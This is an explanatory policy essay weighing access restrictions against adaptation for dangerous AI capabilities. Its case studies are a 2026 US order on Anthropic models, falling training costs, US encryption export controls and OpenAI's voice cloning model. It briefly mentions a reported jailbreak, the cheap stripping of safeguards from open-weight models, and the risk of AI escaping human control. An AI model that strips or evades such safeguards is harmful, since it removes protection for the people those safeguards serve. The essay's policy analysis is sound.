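# When AI Risk Policy Should Stop Restricting a Capability and Fund Adaptation Instead

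## Restriction, adaptation and how AI capabilities spread

Some abilities of advanced AI systems are dangerous in the wrong hands. A model that finds software flaws helps both the people who fix them and the people who exploit them, and a model that can teach virology can teach it to terrorists as well as students. Governments and AI companies can respond by restricting access or by adapting. Access restriction limits who can obtain or use a capability, for example when a company withholds a model or vets its users, or when a government requires a licence or controls exports. Adaptation assumes the capability will spread and reduces the resulting harm, for example through faster software repairs or screening of synthetic DNA orders. The policy question is when governments should shift their effort from restriction to adaptation, and whether they have to choose between them.

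On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees, the German broadcaster DW reported. According to Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions*, the concern was a reported jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Four days after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Claude models are closed, so people can use them only through a service the developer controls. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the Chinese model, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts its cyber capabilities level with those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in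 February. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded that governments should worry less about guardrails and export bans and more about tightening the security of their own and private systems. Uren called keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". The events of that June support a slightly weaker conclusion. GLM-5.2 matched a four-month-old model but not Mythos 5, so the order did keep the strongest tools from some people for eighteen days. It did not limit access to the level of capability that had been the best available in February. A restriction of this kind delays access, and its value depends on the length of the delay and what people do in that time.

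### The path from a capability to harm

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, divide the path from an AI capability to the damage it causes into five steps. Their example is spear phishing, which is fraudulent email written to fool a specific person. The table lists the five steps for this example and the measures that can intervene just before each one.

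| Step | In the spear-phishing example | Measures that act just before it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a general-purpose model | Leave the capability out; train the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals gain access to the model | Staged release; access only through the developer's service; bans on abusive customers |
| Use | A criminal automates tailored emails to a firm's staff | Avoidance: make staff names and contact details hard to find; threaten credible punishment |
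| Initial harm | An employee falls for one, and the criminal gets into sensitive files | Defence: staff training; warnings on suspect mail; few people with access, and only with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells an arms maker's documents to a foreign state | Remedy: plant false documents on the servers; discourage staff with unwritten know-how from working for that state |

Refusal training and decisions not to build act at the development step, and access restrictions act at the diffusion step. Adaptation covers the last three steps. Bernardi and colleagues define it as reducing the expected harm from a given level of diffusion of a given capability, so an adaptation measure has to work even if access to the AI doesn't change. Avoidance makes the harmful act harder or more costly to attempt, defence lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy limits the damage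 if it does.

Punishment counts as avoidance in this scheme because, although courts impose it after the harm, fear of it discourages harmful use beforehand. Screening DNA orders is also avoidance. A customer who cannot buy a sequence will experience it as a restriction, but it limits a material that an attacker needs and leaves the AI capability alone. Asking what a rule keeps from people resolves most of the confusion over whether it is "restriction" or "adaptation".

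Bernardi and colleagues point out that climate policy has the same division, with countries both cutting emissions and preparing for the warming that happens anyway. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The terms are less settled in AI policy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats "adaptation" as one category of resilience measure, which changes a system so that later shocks do less damage. Other resilience measures prevent a shock or keep services running through one. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" for a society's capacity to adapt, and "adaptation" for everything it does downstream of diffusion.

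Restricting a capability hinders legitimate users as well as malicious ones. A developer that removes virology from a model hampers medical students along with would-be poisoners, and some developers will release models without safeguards regardless of what any one country requires. Adaptation has to address each kind of misuse separately, whereas a limit on a model's diffusion covers every later misuse at once. For example, training a firm's staff to spot phishing does not protect the firm against an attack on its software.

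### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Capabilities would diffuse even if nobody ever published or leaked a model, because the cost of building one to a given standard keeps falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, set out a simple model of this. A developer spends *i* dollars on computing power for training. The money buys a number of operations, f_h(*i*), that depends on the price of chips. Those operations produce a level of performance that depends on the quality of the algorithms, f_a. Performance is then

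p = f_a(f_h(*i*))

and both functions rise over time. Hold *p* fixed, and the spending it requires falls, so more people can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. Hold *i* fixed, and performance rises, which they call the performance effect. A large company reaches some dangerous capability before anyone else. A mid-sized firm gets there later and an individual later still, by which time the large company has moved on to something stronger. Capabilities therefore spread without the leaders losing their lead.

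The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

Cheaper chips contribute the least to the spread of AI capabilities. Hardware delivers about 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Better algorithms and training data contribute much more, with the main estimates, discussed below, ranging from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Developers can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is loosely called distillation. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that this probably reduces the computing needed several-fold, and far more for a developer who wants only one narrow skill, which is often all that misuse requires. But the resulting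 models can be weaker than the original. Among smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, the largest scored 62% on a test of graduate-level science questions and the smallest 34%, against 72% for R1 itself. A leading company can also prevent distillation of its best model by not giving outsiders access to it.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the price of running frontier models at a given level of benchmark performance has also dropped five- to tenfold a year.

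The cost of building frontier models has risen instead, because the leading companies put their efficiency gains into bigger models and increase their spending as well. Computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, against $433 million in the whole of 2023. That total includes serving customers and running experiments as well as training, but only a handful of companies can match it.

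Pilz and colleagues allow for an exception that matters a good deal for misuse, which is that performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, and more accurate software would be of no use. Once a capability is near its ceiling, the leaders stop pulling away and everyone else catches up. A defender can then no longer count on having the better model, but may still have more chips and run more copies.

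### From $100 million to $1 million

If training a model with some dangerous capability costs $100 million today and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will reach $1 million after ln(100)/ln(*r*) years. For *r* = 3, that is 4.2 years.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues on models from 2012 to 2023, and it covers only pre-training, the phase in which a model learns from bulk text. More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, a cost of $100 million falls to $1 million in two years. MIRI, a research institute that favours halting frontier development, finds 16-fold to 60-fold a year in models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*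 (2025), and expects about twentyfold for the following year. These rates measure computing power, not dollars, so the last column of the table also includes the 1.3-fold annual gain from cheaper chips.

| Annual fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | Years from $100 million to $1 million | With cheaper chips as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | Epoch AI, low end | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
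| 10× | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 20× | MIRI, expectation | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 50× | Epoch AI, high end | 1.2 | 1.1 |

A three-year defence programme would finish with time to spare on the top row's figures and far too late on the bottom row's, and the evidence does not rule out either. Epoch AI calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Developers rarely disclose how much computing they used, models can score higher on benchmarks by training for the test, and the calculations leave out the cost of the stronger model whose outputs a cheaper one learned from.

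The fall may also not continue at a steady rate for any one capability. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) traces most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 to the move to the transformer architecture and a better balance between model size and training data. Both help more in larger training runs. If that is right, part of the apparent yearly progress comes from companies doing larger training runs, and a small group reproducing an old capability on a small budget may not get the full benefit.

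Few attackers will train a model themselves, because anyone who has a model's weights can run it without paying to train it. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a single cluster of a few chips can run it (Barnett 2026, *The Closing Window*). The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive, and no government could confirm that every copy had been deleted. Small teams can cheaply remove the safeguards from a model they have downloaded. Weights also leak when a developer has not decided to publish them. Meta's Llama appeared online a week after the company began giving it to researchers on request.

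A capability becomes widely available when the best-funded developer willing to publish weights catches up, which happens well before its cost falls to a million dollars. The million-dollar mark is therefore a poor measure of when a capability spreads. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in 2026 that open models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks, and Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across capabilities. At a rate of tenfold a year, costs fall only two- to fourfold in four to seven months.

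### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this interval the adaptation buffer. It begins when someone demonstrates a dangerous capability, or can clearly forecast it, and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time a government knows roughly what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. Pilz and colleagues had described much the same interval as a "critical period".

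Policy can lengthen the buffer at either end. Developers and governments can delay wide availability, as happens whenever a company keeps a frontier model private and open equivalents follow months later. Researchers can also produce the clear forecast sooner. Toner's example is the uplift trial, an experiment that measures how much better people perform a harmful task with an AI system than without it. Toner judged that the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun, because OpenAI had said that its models were on the cusp of giving such help.

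Suppose a defence takes 24 months to protect people after the decision to fund it, and the buffer is six months. People are then exposed for 18 months. A restriction that delays wide availability by a year cuts the exposure to six months. A forecast that comes a year earlier has the same effect if somebody acts on it, without restricting legitimate users. With both, the defence is ready six months before the capability becomes widely available.

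Toner acknowledges that this may not be enough. Someone may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. The owners of power grids and water systems may also be unable to overhaul their security in the time they get.

### Fixed-capability and frontier targets

Whether a restriction can last depends on what it targets. Toner distinguishes two kinds of target. A fixed-capability target, such as keeping novices from engineering smallpox, is defined by a set level of ability. A frontier target, such as knowing who is building the world's most powerful models, moves with the most advanced systems. Frontier rules keep applying to a few very large companies because the frontier stays expensive, while a fixed-capability rule has to cover more people every year as the capability spreads.

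If a model needs 10,000 advanced chips to train, a threefold annual improvement in algorithms would cut that to about 1,100 chips in two years, and a tenfold improvement would cut it to 100. A regulator trying to stop anyone from building that model would have to watch a few giant data centres at first and university departments by the end. Toner compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until anyone with a large enough plot of land came under suspicion. On this view, export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that frontier training may take.

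Barnett starts from the same falling costs but reaches a different policy. Because a dangerous model is so hard to contain once it exists, Barnett argues, governments should keep the ability to stop anyone from training it. They would track chips now and later restrict research that makes training cheaper, to slow the fall in costs. Rival states would have to inspect each other's data centres, and the regime would have to be working before the dangerous model appeared. Toner's argument concerns misuse by criminals and terrorists and expressly excludes the risk of AI systems escaping human control, which is a large part of what worries Barnett.

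The June 2026 order mixed the two kinds of target. It named one company's two most advanced models, but if the fear was that foreign hackers would reach a certain level of skill, the target was a fixed capability, and the order could only delay when they reached it.

Toner grants that defenders with the newest model can sometimes beat attackers with last year's, so the frontier can matter even for misuse. This works where finding a weakness first lets the defender repair it, as in software, and where somebody carries out the repair. Pilz and colleagues doubt that the advantage extends to biology, where even a very capable protein model may not find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one helped to design.

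### "Stop" and "fund" are two decisions

A government can restrict a capability and pay for adaptation to it at the same time. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restriction. Toner rejects holding capabilities back indefinitely but favours limited delays to open release. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, says societal preparation must "reinforce, not replace" the governance of the models themselves.

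Whether to keep a restriction depends on how much longer it can delay the capability's spread and how much the people it shuts out lose. Funding a defence is a separate decision, which depends on how bad the harm could be and how long the defence takes to build. Funding usually has to start while the restriction still holds, because a defence that takes two years to build won't be ready in time if the government waits for the restriction to fail.

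Adaptation also changes how long a restriction is needed. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release is too dangerous when the threat, the capability and the setting in which people use the model together exceed society's resilience. Weights that are too dangerous to publish one year can therefore become acceptable later if defences improve. Release can itself improve defences by letting defenders run and adapt the model on their own machines, but only if they move faster than the attackers who also download it.

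US policy in the summer of 2026 already combined restriction and adaptation. The June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary government review of frontier models before release also provided for a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, which the administration announced in July. Aspen Digital complained that the government had put restrictions on models ahead of helping critical infrastructure operators defend themselves.

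## US export controls on encryption

From the 1970s until January 2000, the US government used export law to block most foreign access to strong encryption. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a string of binary digits, can read it. Officials feared that if strong encryption spread, police and intelligence agencies could no longer read the messages they intercepted. Businesses and private citizens wanted the same technology to protect themselves from thieves and spies, so restricting it also restricted a defence. Adaptation meant giving police and intelligence agencies other ways to work once their targets had encryption.

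### Public cryptography and the munitions list

According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), cryptography in the United States was largely the province of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, until the 1970s. Two developments ended that. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography, in which each user has a pair of related keys, one published and one secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the published key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt it, so strangers can communicate privately without first meeting to exchange a key. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher for commercial and unclassified use. IBM's original design had a 128-bit key. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption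 Export Controls* records that IBM submitted a 56-bit version after discussions with the NSA, and critics suspected that the agency wanted a cipher it could break.

The Arms Export Control Act let the president list items as munitions, and the list covered virtually all encryption. Exporters needed a State Department licence, the NSA advised on applications, and no court could review the decision to list a product as a munition. Showing encryption software to a foreigner counted as exporting it, even at a conference inside the United States. Justice Department lawyers had warned in 1978 that requiring scientists to get a licence before sharing their own cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional, but the rules remained in force.

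No law limited the encryption Americans could use at home. For commercial exports, the State Department generally allowed keys of up to 40 bits, with some exceptions for DES software going to banks and American-controlled subsidiaries. In the mid-1990s, Netscape therefore shipped a 128-bit version of its browser to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Other companies complained that making two versions was impractical.

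### What a longer key buys

The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion. Each extra bit doubles that number, so a 56-bit key has 65,536 (2^16) times as many.

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, showed how little protection this gave. It spent less than $250,000 to build a machine from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips, and entered it in a contest to break a DES message. The machine tried more than 88 billion keys a second and found the right one after 56 hours. The table shows how long a machine that fast would take to try every key at the lengths that mattered in export policy.

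| Key length | Place in US export policy | Number of keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | General limit until 1996 | 1.1 trillion | 12.5 seconds |
| 56 bits | Widely exportable from 1998 | 72,000 trillion | 9.5 days |
| 64 bits | Threshold for mass-market products in the 1998 international rules | 18 million trillion | 6.6 years |
| 128 bits | Exportable to most users from 2000 | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

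On average, a search finds the right key halfway through, which takes about six seconds for a 40-bit key and just under five days for a 56-bit key. The EFF was lucky to find its key after searching only a quarter of the possibilities. EFF's *Cracking DES* reports that six months later the same machine, working with nearly 100,000 computers on the internet, broke another DES message in 22 hours and 15 minutes. Officials had been claiming that it would take months for multimillion-dollar networks of computers to decrypt one DES message.

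Lengthening a key from 40 bits to 128 takes almost no extra computation for the person encrypting a message, but makes it infeasible for anyone to try every key. Encryption therefore lacked the cost barrier that slows the spread of AI training, and a competent programmer anywhere could write a strong cipher from published papers. Where the controls worked, they did so because most people used whatever encryption came with American browsers and operating systems. Only a few companies made those products, so making them was a chokepoint, a step that few actors control and where a rule can still be effective.

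### Key escrow and the Clipper chip

The Clinton administration tried to let strong encryption spread while preserving the government's ability to decrypt it. In April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls with an 80-bit cipher that the NSA had designed and kept secret. The government would split a copy of each chip's unique built-in key between two agencies, which would release the halves to investigators with legal authority for a wiretap. Giving a copy of a key to a third party is called key escrow, though officials later preferred "key recovery".

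Every Clipper call began with a block of data that let investigators identify the chip and contained the call's key in encrypted form. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with a checksum of only 16 bits. A user could try random blocks until one passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average, and then make a call that investigators could not decrypt. The scheme was also voluntary, and hardly anyone bought the phones. Criminals who knew about the escrow had good reason to avoid them, as did foreign customers, because the US government held the spare keys.

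Escrow remained a condition of export. In October 1996 the administration moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department and let companies export products with key recovery at any key length. Companies could also export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if they promised to develop a recovery system. The administration dropped that condition in 1998 and allowed 56-bit exports to all but a few embargoed countries. Route Fifty's *White House OKs export of some strong encryption* (1998) dates the announcement to September, two months after the EFF's machine had shown that a modest organisation could read 56-bit messages.

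### Zimmermann, Bernstein and code as speech

In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program that gave ordinary people strong public-key encryption for email. Copies soon reached the internet and spread abroad, and in 1993 federal investigators began to examine whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a licence. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without bringing charges. For three years Zimmermann faced the risk of prison, but the investigation did not take the program out of circulation. During that time MIT Press published PGP's full source code as a book, which needed no licence.

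Phil Karn, an engineer, sued after the State Department let him export a book containing encryption code but refused a licence for a diskette holding the same code. He argued that the ciphers were already available abroad or too weak to matter. A federal district court in Washington declined to examine that argument because it considered the harm from proliferation a foreign policy judgment for the president.

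Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley, had more success. A California district court held that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, as speech. In May 1999 a federal appeals court agreed by two votes to one that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The majority objected that officials could refuse a licence on grounds as vague as national security or foreign policy interests, with no firm deadline and no appeal to a court. The dissenting judge argued that most people use encryption code to protect their communications, not to express ideas, and that exporting it is closer to conduct than to speech.

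On September 30, 1999, the appeals court withdrew the ruling and agreed to rehear the case. After the rules changed in January 2000, it sent the case back to the original three judges. The Commerce Department then reportedly told Bernstein that posting the code online was allowed. In April 2000, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that to regulate such speech, the government would have to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them.

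### The evidence that foreigners already had it

At the request of Congress, the National Research Council reviewed cryptography policy through a committee with members from law, intelligence and computer science. Its 1996 report concluded that policy should promote the wide use of cryptography. *NRC Cryptography Report* (Gilmore, 1996), a post to an activists' mailing list, includes its recommendation that export controls be "progressively relaxed but not eliminated". The committee wanted DES to be exportable at once, and Tech Monitor reported that it opposed aggressive promotion of key escrow but supported pilot projects. The committee also urged the government to give high priority to police codebreaking, so it recommended relaxing the restriction and funding adaptation together.

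The administration's October 1996 policy followed little of this advice. Officials could easily dispute the argument that strong encryption would spread despite export controls as long as nobody had a current count of foreign products. Surveys had provided such counts since 1993. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999), a George Washington University report and the last of these surveys before the policy changed, found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than in December 1997. At least 167 used ciphers stronger than DES. The researchers judged the average quality of foreign and American products to be comparable.

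Americans for Computer Privacy, a lobby group for looser controls, paid for part of the survey. Its entries came from a public call for information, trade publications and web searches, so it lists what was on sale but not how many people used it. An earlier study by the Commerce Department and the NSA, which Hoffman and colleagues summarise, found that American software still dominated world markets and that some foreign products were less secure than their labels claimed. But it also found that customers could not tell which products were weaker, and sometimes bought the foreign one because it looked stronger.

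Hoffman and colleagues also cite a government advisory committee's account of Brokat, a German company that started by selling banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half the European internet banking market, though encryption made up a tenth or less of its revenue. The export limit helped create a foreign supplier that competed with American companies in other products.

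In September 1999, three months after the survey, the administration announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a one-time technical review. The White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) cites growing world demand for strong encryption as one reason. The survey was only one of several pressures. The appeals court had ruled for Bernstein that May, the EFF had discredited DES, and 258 members of the House, a majority, had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls. The timing doesn't show which of these mattered most. An earlier round of the survey had already provided strong evidence of foreign supply in 1997, when it found 656 products, but that evidence did not change the policy on its own.

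### The foreign availability test

Export law has a formal procedure, called a foreign availability assessment, for deciding whether a control has become pointless because foreigners sell the same thing. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, explains how it works in *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*.

Any party can file a claim at any time asking for a control to be lifted. An exporter whose licence application the Bureau has refused has 90 days to file a claim about that sale. An official technical advisory committee can also certify that a product is available to one of the listed "controlled countries", which include China and Russia, and the Commerce Secretary can start an assessment without a request. The evidence has to show four things:

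- The product really can be had in the country concerned, because someone makes it there or because the country can buy it elsewhere.
- The supplier is outside US jurisdiction.
- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- It is comparable in quality, judged on matters such as function, performance and service life.

When an exporter claims that a controlled product is available abroad, the Secretary has four months from the start of the assessment to decide. If the Secretary accepts the claim, the government lifts the control or grants the licence, unless there is a foreign policy reason to refuse. The president can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying countries' governments to cut off the foreign supply.

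Exporters seldom use the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request* estimated that two respondents would each spend 255 hours on the paperwork. But an assessment in 2014 and 2015 did find that China could get comparable machines for etching computer chips from non-American suppliers. The test covers only controls imposed for national security, so a government that restricts an AI model on other grounds would not have to meet it.

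US officials have never had to consider foreign supply when controlling encryption exports. The arms export law did not require it, and when encryption moved to the Commerce Department, whose law did, the president removed the requirement for encryption. Clinton (1996) gave two reasons in *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products*. Exports could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and the government could not argue about foreign supply in public or in court without revealing secrets. The first reason has some force, because a strong cipher sold in Zurich hinders eavesdropping less than one built into every copy of a popular American program. The second made the government's claim impossible for outsiders to check. The regulation still excluded encryption from the requirement in June 2026.

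### What the police got in exchange

The September 1999 announcement came with a bill, the Cyberspace Electronic Security Act. It would have set rules for when companies holding customers' spare decryption keys had to hand them to investigators, and protected investigators' techniques from disclosure. It would also have authorised $80 million over four years for a Technical Support Center at the FBI, to help federal, state and local police deal with encrypted evidence. An early draft would have made it easier for police to secretly enter homes and offices and disable the security on computers. The ACLU's *Clinton Administration Relaxes Encryption Rules* reports that the administration dropped that provision after privacy advocates denounced it.

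Congress never passed the bill, so it never authorised the $80 million. The FBI instead asked for smaller sums in its yearly budgets. In *Fiscal Year 2001 Budget Request*, FBI director Louis Freeh (2000) asked the Senate for $7 million for "counterencryption". This was about 0.2% of the bureau's $3.3 billion budget request and roughly a third of the $20 million a year that the bill implied. Freeh said that 53 new investigations had encountered encryption in 1999. A year later, in *FY 2002 Budget Request*, Freeh (2001) asked for the same $7 million in almost the same words, again to develop an "initial operating capability". The repeated wording suggests the first request had not produced much, although a second instalment could have been worded the same way.

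In July 2001, the journalist Declan McCullagh reported in *FBI gets cash to spend on anti-encryption research* that a Senate committee had put $7 million for this work into a spending bill. This was nearly three years after the administration first promised the centre and 18 months after the controls ended. The adaptation lead time, the time from deciding to fund a defence until it protects people, was therefore longer than the period in which the restriction could have protected them in the meantime.

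Freeh kept complaining about encryption after leaving the FBI. LinuxSecurity's *Former FBI chief takes on encryption* quotes testimony that police had received "no legal means" to deal with the problem, unlike in Britain, where refusing to hand over a key could bring up to two years in prison.

The NSA adapted on a different scale. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a programme, with a budget of about $250 million a year, to weaken and get around commercial encryption. Michael Hayden, who ran the agency from 1999 to 2005, has said that it lost the fight over Clipper and then had some of the best years in the history of electronic surveillance. More communication had moved online, and much of it was still unencrypted. The police could not use the NSA's surveillance in most ordinary criminal cases.

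### Whether the delay was worth it

Officials defended the controls as a way to gain time. Barbara McNamara, the NSA's deputy director, told Congress in 1999 that sudden decontrol would make the agency lose essential intelligence. The National Research Council's committee, which wanted looser rules, accepted that the controls had helped delay the spread of strong cryptography abroad. In a 2000 report on its foreign policy controls, the Commerce Department said the controls "can be very effective", since only a few, mostly friendly countries could make highly sophisticated products. A survey that found products from 35 countries seems to conflict with this claim, although many of those products were weak.

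The length of the delay is hard to establish because encryption came into wide use so long after the rules changed. In early 2016, sixteen years after the January 2000 rule, fewer than half the web pages loaded in Firefox were encrypted. WhatsApp turned on encryption for all its users, about a billion people, that April. The controls may have mattered little by the late 1990s, with cost, inconvenience and indifference holding encryption back. Or their effects may have long outlasted them, because they kept strong encryption from becoming the default while engineers were still designing the web. If so, the policy was a greater success for the NSA and did more harm to everyone whose unprotected data criminals stole in those years.

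Some of the harm became visible only in 2015. The designers of SSL, the protocol that protects web connections, had included deliberately weak "export" options so that American software could legally connect to foreign customers' software. These options used 40-bit keys to encrypt messages and 512-bit public keys to set up the connection. (Attackers break public keys by solving a mathematical problem, not by trying every value, so the lengths of these keys aren't comparable with those in the table.) After 2000 nobody needed the export options, but many servers still supported them.

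Researchers disclosed the FREAK flaw in March 2015. An attacker placed between a browser and a website altered the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, and because of bugs in widely used software, browsers accepted it although they had never requested one. The attacker could then factor the key in a few hours with about $100 of rented computing, and read or alter the traffic. Many servers reused the same key for long periods, so factoring one key could expose many connections. At the time of the announcement, more than a third of the web servers with certificates that browsers trusted accepted export-grade requests. The researchers demonstrated the attack on the NSA's own public website.

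Logjam followed in May. It used a similar trick on Diffie–Hellman key exchange, another way of setting up a connection, but the fault lay in the protocol. The server's signature did not cover the choice of encryption strength, so even a browser without bugs could not tell that an attacker had changed it. Most of the vulnerable servers also used the same 512-bit prime number. After a week of calculation on that prime, the researchers could break an individual connection in about a minute, which exposed 7% of the million most popular websites. They estimated that a state could do the same calculation for the most common 1,024-bit prime and then read connections to 18% of those sites without interfering with them.

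No large-scale criminal use of either flaw is known, and the export rules were not the only cause. Programmers made the mistakes behind FREAK, and server operators had 15 years to switch off options they no longer needed. But those options existed only because of the rules, and they endangered Americans, whose security the rules were never meant to weaken. Removing an old cipher from millions of machines is slow, and the move to longer and quantum-safe keys is running into the same problem. A restriction that weakens shared software can therefore keep doing damage after the government lifts it.

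In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan cite the encryption controls as an extraordinary government intervention that was later relaxed, after which encryption became the basis of online banking and commerce. They are right about the benefits, but the case applies only partly to other dangerous capabilities. Strong encryption protected far more people than it endangered, and the agencies that feared it had other ways to collect intelligence. Releasing a technology that mainly helps attackers would not bring the same net benefit.

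### What remains, and the return of the access dispute

The United States still controls encryption exports. The January 2000 rule, which the Commerce Department broadened after companies and privacy groups criticised the draft, replaced licences with a review for most products. It kept a ban on exports to seven countries that the US government listed as sponsors of terrorism. Later changes cut the paperwork further. Most consumer products now need no individual licence, and since 2021 people who publish source code with standard ciphers have not had to notify the government. Companies still have to classify their products, submit some of the more sensitive ones for review, report certain sales, and get a licence to sell some products to governments outside a list of mostly allied countries.

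The argument about police access came back when phone makers began encrypting by default. In 2014 Apple released an iPhone operating system that it could not unlock itself, and FBI director James Comey warned that investigators were "going dark". In February 2016 a court ordered Apple to write software to help the FBI get into the phone of one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple refused. The FBI dropped the case the next month after paying an outside firm to break into the phone. The Technical Support Center had been meant to provide this kind of capability.

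Governments have since aimed their demands at the companies that run online services, a few of which hold the messages of billions of people. Early in 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers instead of building a way in. American officials objected and announced in August that Britain had dropped the demand. By October, newspapers reported a new order limited to British users' data. As with the 40-bit browser, most of the people who lost protection were law-abiding customers of a large American company, and a determined criminal could still install other encryption software.

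Opponents of such access gained a new example of its risks in 2024, when US officials disclosed that Chinese state hackers had broken into American telephone companies, including systems the companies use to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. That December, officials from the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency advised Americans to use encrypted messaging.

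## Voice cloning

Voice cloning uses an AI model to generate new speech that sounds like a particular person. Strong encryption mostly protects its users, which was a good reason to let it spread. Cloned voices have good uses too, such as dubbing films and giving speech back to people who have lost it, but they don't protect the relatives and finance departments that fraudsters call. One leading developer therefore held back its cloning model and asked banks to prepare for such models. By then a rival was already selling the capability for a few dollars a month, and anyone could download an open model with a similar ability.

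### How a model copies a voice from a few seconds

Older speech software joined recorded fragments of one speaker, so imitating a new speaker meant recording a new set of fragments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) describes how a cloning system works from a short sample instead. A speaker encoder turns the sample into a list of numbers that captures what sets the voice apart. A second component uses those numbers to compute how a written text should sound in that voice from moment to moment, and a third converts the result into audio.

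A voice cloning system does nearly all its learning before it receives a sample of the target voice. Developers train it on speech from many people, paired with transcripts, and it learns how pronunciation, pitch and rhythm vary between speakers. A fifteen-second sample only has to show which of those speakers the target voice resembles, because the system can then predict the sounds missing from the sample.

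OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes the last stage of speech generation in one voice-cloning model. Given a 15-second sample of a speaker and its transcript, Voice Engine starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until the result is close to how that speaker would say the new text. OpenAI does not retrain the model for each speaker, so copying one more voice takes almost no extra work. A voicemail greeting or a video on social media can supply the sample.

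### Voice Engine

OpenAI developed Voice Engine in late 2022. In 2023 the company used it to power ChatGPT's spoken replies and a text-to-speech service for developers, but customers could choose only from preset voices based on recordings of professional actors. Starting that summer, OpenAI showed senior policymakers what the model could do, so some governments knew of it months before the public did.

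OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (March 29, 2024) announced that a small group of partners would preview its voice-cloning model, with no wide release. Doctors at a neuroscience institute affiliated with Brown University had used the model and a video made for a school project to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost fluent speech to a brain tumour. Partners had to get the original speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio and monitored its use.

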